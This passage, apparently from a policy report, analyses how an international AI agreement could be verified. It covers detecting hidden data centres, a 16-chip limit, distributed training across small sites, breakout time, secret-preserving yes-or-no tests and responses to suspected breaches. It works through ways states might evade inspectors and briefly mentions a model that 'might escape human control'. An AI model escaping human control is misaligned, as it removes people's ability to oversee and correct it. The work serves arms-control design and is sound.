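A large data centre is hard to hide because of the power it uses. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. That requires heavy transmission lines and substations, which are visible even in public satellite images. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which infrared sensors can detect. According to a 2023 estimate, only about 500 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 7,700 H100s.

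The table shows how quickly these signs fade as sites get smaller. The times assume 50% utilisation at 16-bit precision. The last three columns give the draft agreement's ratings for checks by other countries, which are judgements rather than measured detection rates.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity data | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
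| 100,000 | 130 MW | 5.6 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.3 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 23 days | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 130 kW | 7.6 months | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 21 kW | 4 years | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |

These ratings may be optimistic if a state is trying to conceal the site. The draft *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. A state could build underground, and satellite images might show the digging without revealing its purpose. It could also generate its own electricity, or disguise the data centre as another kind of plant that uses a lot of power. *How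 to Catch a GPU* suggests visiting sites such as aluminium smelters to check that they are not disguised data centres.

Electricity data also produce false alarms. Ansari points out that the data cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would wrongly flag a site. If analysts screened 10,000 industrial sites in one country and wrongly flagged 1%, they would have 100 sites to investigate. The draft agreement allows 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, so clearing all 100 through these inspections would take five years.

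A small training run may use too little power to stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model, in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, no more than many office buildings use.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for the people and plans behind a hidden site as well as the building. The IAEA has used satellite images and documents from governments about undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence prompted its request for a special inspection in North Korea. The draft agreement would set up an office to receive such information but would not require anyone to spy. It assumes that governments would do so anyway for their own security.

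Intelligence agencies may be unwilling to share their evidence because doing so could expose a source. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that nothing exists, particularly if the other state has good counterintelligence.

Building and running a large data centre takes researchers, technicians, suppliers and cooling engineers, any of whom might report activity that satellites cannot see. Wasil and colleagues cite the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million after the firm paid a $415 million settlement.

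Reporting one's own government to foreign inspectors is far more dangerous. The draft agreement would offer informants and their families asylum, allow anonymous reports, and cancel any contract that forbade informants to speak. The proposal is cautious about adding payments, which could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. A state might also prevent its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

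The draft rates whistleblowers as very useful for international checks at sites of every size. That seems doubtful for the smallest sites, because one person can run 16 chips alone, with no colleague who could report them. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work even for large projects.

### The 16-chip rule

Small groups of chips are hard to find, so a treaty has to decide which ones inspectors may ignore. The November 2025 version of the draft agreement requires any group with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be over the limit if they were in one building.

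Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but might have to move them to a larger data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The calculation behind the number is simple. At 50% utilisation, the largest group allowed outside a monitored facility performs:

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that rate, it needs about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires developers to report a run, and about four years to reach the prohibited 10^24. At 8-bit precision the times halve to 7.3 days and two years, which are the paper's figures. An owner could evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but completing a prohibited run would take years.

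The rule protects less well against changes to existing models. Sixteen chips could reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in under five months, or in ten weeks at 8-bit precision.

The main benefit for inspectors is that they don't have to work out what hidden chips were doing. If they find 40 H100s in an undeclared building, the owner has broken the treaty, whether the chips were training a model or switched off. The rule adds a limit on stockpiles of unmonitored chips to the treaty's limit on training.

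The treaty text gives parties 120 days to move every group of chips above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for groups of fewer than 100 chips is expected to last up to two years. A group of nearly 100 that stayed hidden for that long could complete three forbidden runs. The search would start with the largest sites, and because a few facilities hold most of the chips, this would bring most chips under monitoring within days.

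### Training spread over many small sites

The four-year figure assumes each group works alone, but newer methods of distributed training let many sites share the work. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that connections of less than 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, could be enough.

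Rahman, from the same institute as the draft, simulated training across sites that each stayed below the 16-chip limit. Passing 10^24 FLOP within two years would take less than $2 million of hardware. The cost would rise to $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Much of the extra computation would be wasted, because the model from the largest run would be only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

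These estimates go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman considers the figures above 10^26 especially uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to run for two years. A longer run gives others more time to discover it. If the chance of discovery were 3% each month, for example, it would be 17% over six months and 52% over two years.

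Because training can be distributed across sites, the total number of missing chips matters more than the size of any one site. At 50% utilisation, about 6,300 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 63 could perform 10^24. Those are 0.03% and 0.0003% of a world stock of 20 million. Spreading the work across sites would require more chips, but a registry with a million chips missing would still be far too inaccurate to rule out a training run of either size.

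*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips first and looking for data centres second, because if many sites can act as one, finding the large ones does not show how much computing power a party has. MIRI adds that monitoring large sites gives cheaters a reason to use small ones, and suggests developing chips that can do only inference.

The draft agreement would make this arrangement illegal, because it counts sites that train a model together as one group even if they are far apart. But connections of 100 megabits a second have only 1/250 of the speed that would automatically make the sites a group. Inspectors would therefore have to show that the chips were working together, which removes the rule's main advantage.

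The draft's ban on research into distributed training might prevent improvements, but Rahman's estimates are based on methods already published. The technical body could also lower the limit, perhaps to eight H100s. A cheater would then need more sites, but each would be harder to find.

Rahman proposes limiting the memory of unregistered groups of chips as well as their computing power, because a site with little memory cannot hold a large model. He finds that restricting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would probably not work. He has more confidence in a combination of chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The simulation covers the training but not efforts to detect it, so any estimate of how often this combination would succeed is a judgement.

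### Better ordinary hardware

The 16-chip rule also becomes weaker as chips improve. Rahman uses an estimate that computing power per dollar grows by 37% a year. At that rate, hardware that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000 in 2030, and many more people could afford to reach the limit.

The draft predicts that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if chips and algorithms both kept improving. It says that monitoring those computers would probably be impossible and that trying to do so would be wrong.

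They rely instead on the draft's restrictions on research. In Rahman's model of a world with such a treaty, hardware still improves by 6% a year and software by 50%. After five years, computing power that cost $500,000 at the start would cost about $370,000, and a run of a given size would achieve as much as one nearly eight times its size at the start. Even fairly successful research restrictions would only delay the need for a lower limit.

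### Silos, warheads and chips

Finding the largest data centres is similar to counting missile silos, because both are fixed and visible from above. SALT I froze 2,672 silos in the United States and the Soviet Union, several times the number of data centres above 10 megawatts estimated in 2023. But a satellite image does not show how many AI chips a data centre contains, and many large ones contain few, whereas a silo had only one likely purpose.

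Individual chips are more like stored warheads, which START and New START did not track. Both fit in a crate, and a chip that is switched off emits nothing detectable. Chips are also far more numerous, and private companies buy and sell them every day. But a stored warhead needs only a missile to become a threat, while hidden chips must run for weeks or months, which requires electricity, cooling and staff.

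The difficulty of finding undeclared chips depends on where the parties set the training threshold. To prevent training runs of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have to account for chips by the thousand, and they would look first at large sites. At 10^24 FLOP, a few dozen missing chips could matter, so the search is more like looking for hidden warheads.

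## Protecting secrets and responding to a suspected breach

An inspector with enough access to find a forbidden training run can also learn a lot about the data centre and the government behind it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Each state must let others see enough to confirm that it is complying, but not so much that they could exploit what they learn in a war or an arms race. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement that depends on inspections.

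### How much access is enough

How closely inspectors must watch depends partly on how quickly a state could cheat. Coe and Vaynman model a state that decides, in each period, whether to arm in secret. In simplified form, an agreement deters it if:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × L ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in that period, and d is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. L is what the state loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains by succeeding, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss, because the agreement ends whether the effort succeeds or inspectors detect it first.

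Suppose L is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need at least an 87.5% chance of detecting it. A state that can cheat quickly must therefore accept much closer inspection, which reveals more of its secrets.

States may refuse inspections even when they have no violation to hide. In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of armed forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed international weapons inspectors for years, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also wanted to question the office that had concealed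 the programmes, but it handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for intermediate-range missiles, but then decided it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The INF Treaty became possible after the United States and the Soviet Union settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

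### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies need more inspection than others, and why the same inspection can expose more secrets. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more about other things when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe applied both variables to 24 weapons technologies.

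| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: several agreements | Warships and armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later satellites: almost no agreements on limits |

Weapons that attack satellites show how the two problems combine. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies both relied on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit such weapons and failed each time, although they were able to agree on missiles. Inspectors would have had to examine the spacecraft, which the Reagan administration considered an unacceptable risk to American secrets.

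A technology's position in the table can change. In 1964, a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in silos and its space rockets looked different from them. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made SALT I easier to verify, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. If the first explanation is right, governments could make AI easier to inspect by separating its uses, for example by running military models only in designated buildings.

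Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" with drones, cyber weapons and later satellites. Their survey covered complete weapons and the platforms that carry them but not components such as microprocessors, so AI's placement is a prediction from their theory rather than a survey result. A limit on computation may also draw the line somewhere other than between military and civilian uses.

To check an ownership cap, inspectors must tell AI chips from other chips, which they can do by their physical features. Because AI chips are distinguishable but deeply integrated into the economy, the cap resembles limits on warships more than limits on cyber weapons. For a training threshold, inspectors must distinguish one large training run from everything else a data centre does. For a cap on research computing, they must judge what each piece of work was for, so this limit is the closest of the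 three to the group where agreements fail.

Even counting stockpiles exposes some secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes secrets that an inspector picks up by accident from secrets that are the evidence of compliance. A better-designed instrument can hide the first kind but not the second. Its example is a treaty that requires states to reveal the locations of their military bases, which an enemy could use to target them. A register of data centres would create the same risk. A use limit exposes more, because it needs both the register and information about what happens inside each building.

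Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating observable behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule against using AI to attack power grids, for example, would not require access to any data centre. They acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that more precise instruments can put more secrets at risk, although they could let inspectors learn more with less access. Even in his declaration-only deal between the United States and China, records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. An analyst could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications to estimate when a company's next model will be ready. The other side could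 also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

A government that fears spying will restrict the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country can then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better data analysis strengthens both the demand for inspections and the demand for secrecy, because it helps to detect violations and to extract secrets.

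Something similar happened in the debate over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A state can muffle the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what a state would risk if caught. Governments could not determine from measurements alone how much uncertainty they should accept.

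Designers can respond by making each test return only a yes or a no. Such a test might repeat some of a data centre's work in a sealed room and report only whether the data centre complied. Baker and colleagues describe this as the minimum output, and it appears to protect a model's weights very well. The 400-billion-weight model from earlier sections occupies 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 trillion bits. Even if a spy rigged the test so that every answer carried one bit of the weights, 1,000 answers a day would take about 17.5 million years to leak them all.

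Smaller secrets are harder to protect this way. The same 1,000 answers a day come to about 46 kilobytes a year, and Baker and colleagues warn that an output measured in kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of answers as well as their length. The timing of honest answers may also reveal, for example, how often a laboratory starts a new experiment.

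The inspected state must also be able to confirm that the instrument sends out nothing else. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this demonstrable control over the information. To demonstrate this control, the inspecting state may have to reveal how its instrument works, which could help the inspected state evade it.

Daley extends the idea to the whole inspection system, which he thinks should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says we can still only guess whether this could withstand a hostile state. He also recommends testing equipment jointly before governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

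### Breakout time at a lawful data centre

The yes-or-no answer also has to arrive in time. Suppose a party has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses it lawfully for inference. If the connections between the chips are fast enough, the operator could switch them to a forbidden training run. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take there at 50% utilisation, and how many chips would take a year to complete each one. A year is the minimum breakout time that American officials sought in the nuclear deal with Iran.

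| Forbidden run (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents that would take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5.6 hours | 63 |
| 10^25 | 2.3 days | 630 |
| 10^26 | 23 days | 6,300 |
| 10^27 | 7.6 months | 63,000 |

To get a year's warning of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the parties would have to limit each other to about 6,300 chips that could work together. Even that limit may not be enough, because a party can lawfully do most of the training beforehand. If the treaty forbids runs of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and save the weights. Continuing to the forbidden size takes another 10^25 FLOP, or 2.3 days on 100,000 chips. The developer would have done 90% of the computation in advance, whereas Iran's permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved it only about a fifth of the work for a bomb.

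### Detecting a run or blocking it

Daley points out that if inspectors discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they can still inform governments but are too late to warn them. Inspectors have to discover the run early enough for governments to decide what to do and stop the computation.

Weekly checks could be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at this data centre. If the first check after the run began detected it, the run would be at most 30% complete and governments would have at least 16 days to respond. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 5.6 hours, so about 130 would fit into one month. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checks usually rises roughly in proportion to their speed. Checking every 5.6 hours instead of every month would therefore cost about 130 times as much, and a run could still finish before anyone responded.

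For low thresholds, monitoring would have to be continuous and connected to a mechanism that can stop the chips. Baker and colleagues mention chips or sealed server enclosures that would block forbidden work. If these worked perfectly, the speed of detection would no longer matter, but no version yet exists that rival states would trust.

The parties would also have to decide who controls a lock on the chips. If the chips run only while both governments keep renewing permission, either government can shut down the other's data centres during a crisis. Requiring both governments to agree before the chips stop would let a cheating government block the shutdown. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that enforce rules as well as verify them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

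The slow connections between small groups of chips described in an earlier section would avoid some of this difficulty because nobody can use them as a remote switch. An operator that wanted to break out would first have to rewire the building. This would add to the breakout time, and inspectors on site would probably see the work.

An agreement can be useful even if breakout time is short. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can work when one side arms quickly and the other responds slowly, provided that monitoring is perfect and exposes nothing useful in war. The slower side would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Under a use limit, it would also still have its chips and could start a matching run the same day.

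Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The prospect of a matching run could deter a state from breaking an agreement to gain an advantage over its rival. But a matching run would be a poor response to a model that might escape human control, because a second such model would add to the danger.

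### Destroyed missiles and idle chips

A use limit is easy to accept but also easy to abandon, because nothing physical has to change. A developer that halts a training run can save the weights and later continue from the same point, whereas a government that wanted its missiles back after destroying them under the INF Treaty would have had to build new ones.

Computing time lost during a pause cannot be saved for later. If 100,000 chips stand idle for 23 days, their owner loses 10^26 FLOP, whereas a state that stops processing plutonium still has the material. The owner would need more chips or higher utilisation afterwards to make up the loss, so a pause can delay a project even if it ends without warning.

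A party that has stopped training can resume within hours, but if it trains a model in violation of the agreement, its rivals may never be able to undo that, because they cannot confirm that every copy of the weights is gone. This favours stopping a suspicious run early, even at the risk of interrupting a lawful one.

The parties could make restraint last longer by destroying surplus chips or storing them under seal. That would lengthen breakout time, but it would also take away the civilian uses that a use limit was meant to protect.

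### Who does the inspecting

Governments can inspect one another, create an organisation to do it, or borrow inspectors from an existing one. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare these arrangements using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

The parties to two-party treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. These institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras that run all the time, eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and other national technical means were in two-party treaties.

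These figures show what governments chose but don't measure how well it worked. They suggest that the United States and China would probably inspect each other under a two-country agreement, and that a wider treaty would need an institution. Mutual inspection makes spying more likely. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* reports that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

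An independent inspector could reduce this risk by telling each side only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, but both states would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and competent. Daley's version is a jointly run secretariat that receives narrow reports of chip use, compares them with inventories and asks for access when the two do not match.

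Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a treaty with many members. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, and send inspectors when the data looked suspicious. They want some inspections to start automatically, because states have rarely demanded one when the suspect had a powerful ally. The organisation would struggle to recruit. They put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

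### From a question to a shutdown

Most suspicious findings will not prove a violation. A broken meter, a software update or an honest mistake in counting FLOP could each produce one. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous finding:

1. Inspectors ask the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. They concentrate on the suspicious site, for example by checking more of its records and interviewing more of its staff.
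3. With the operator's cooperation, they let tests report more than a yes or no. The operator's own employees might check its declarations first, and in the most serious cases inspectors would read the code themselves.
4. They demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate.
5. The other parties threaten a penalty or impose part of one, although they still lack proof.

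The first three responses take time. If the operator has three days to explain and inspectors then investigate for ten, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be more than half finished by the time the inspectors demanded a shutdown, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would have ended on the first day. With a low threshold, the shutdown would therefore have to come before the explanation and investigation.

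Shutdowns are expensive if the operator is innocent. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 100,000 chips costs about $4.8 million a day. If false alarms caused one two-day shutdown a month, the data centre would lose nearly 7% of its working time. Its customers, including any hospitals, would also lose service. A shutdown also gives no assurance about chips at undeclared sites.

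Partial penalties address a different tactic, in which a state commits many small breaches that each look like an accident. It might hide a tenth of a forbidden run in each of ten unexplained discrepancies. If the other parties excused every discrepancy for lack of proof, the state would finish the run. If each discrepancy carried an independent 20% chance of a penalty, the state would have about an 11% chance of avoiding all penalties. An honest operator with faulty meters would face the same odds, so the penalty for each discrepancy would have to be small.

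Real accidents can also destroy an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Daley recommends that parties to an AI agreement decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond, starting with measures such as extra inspections or loss of market access.
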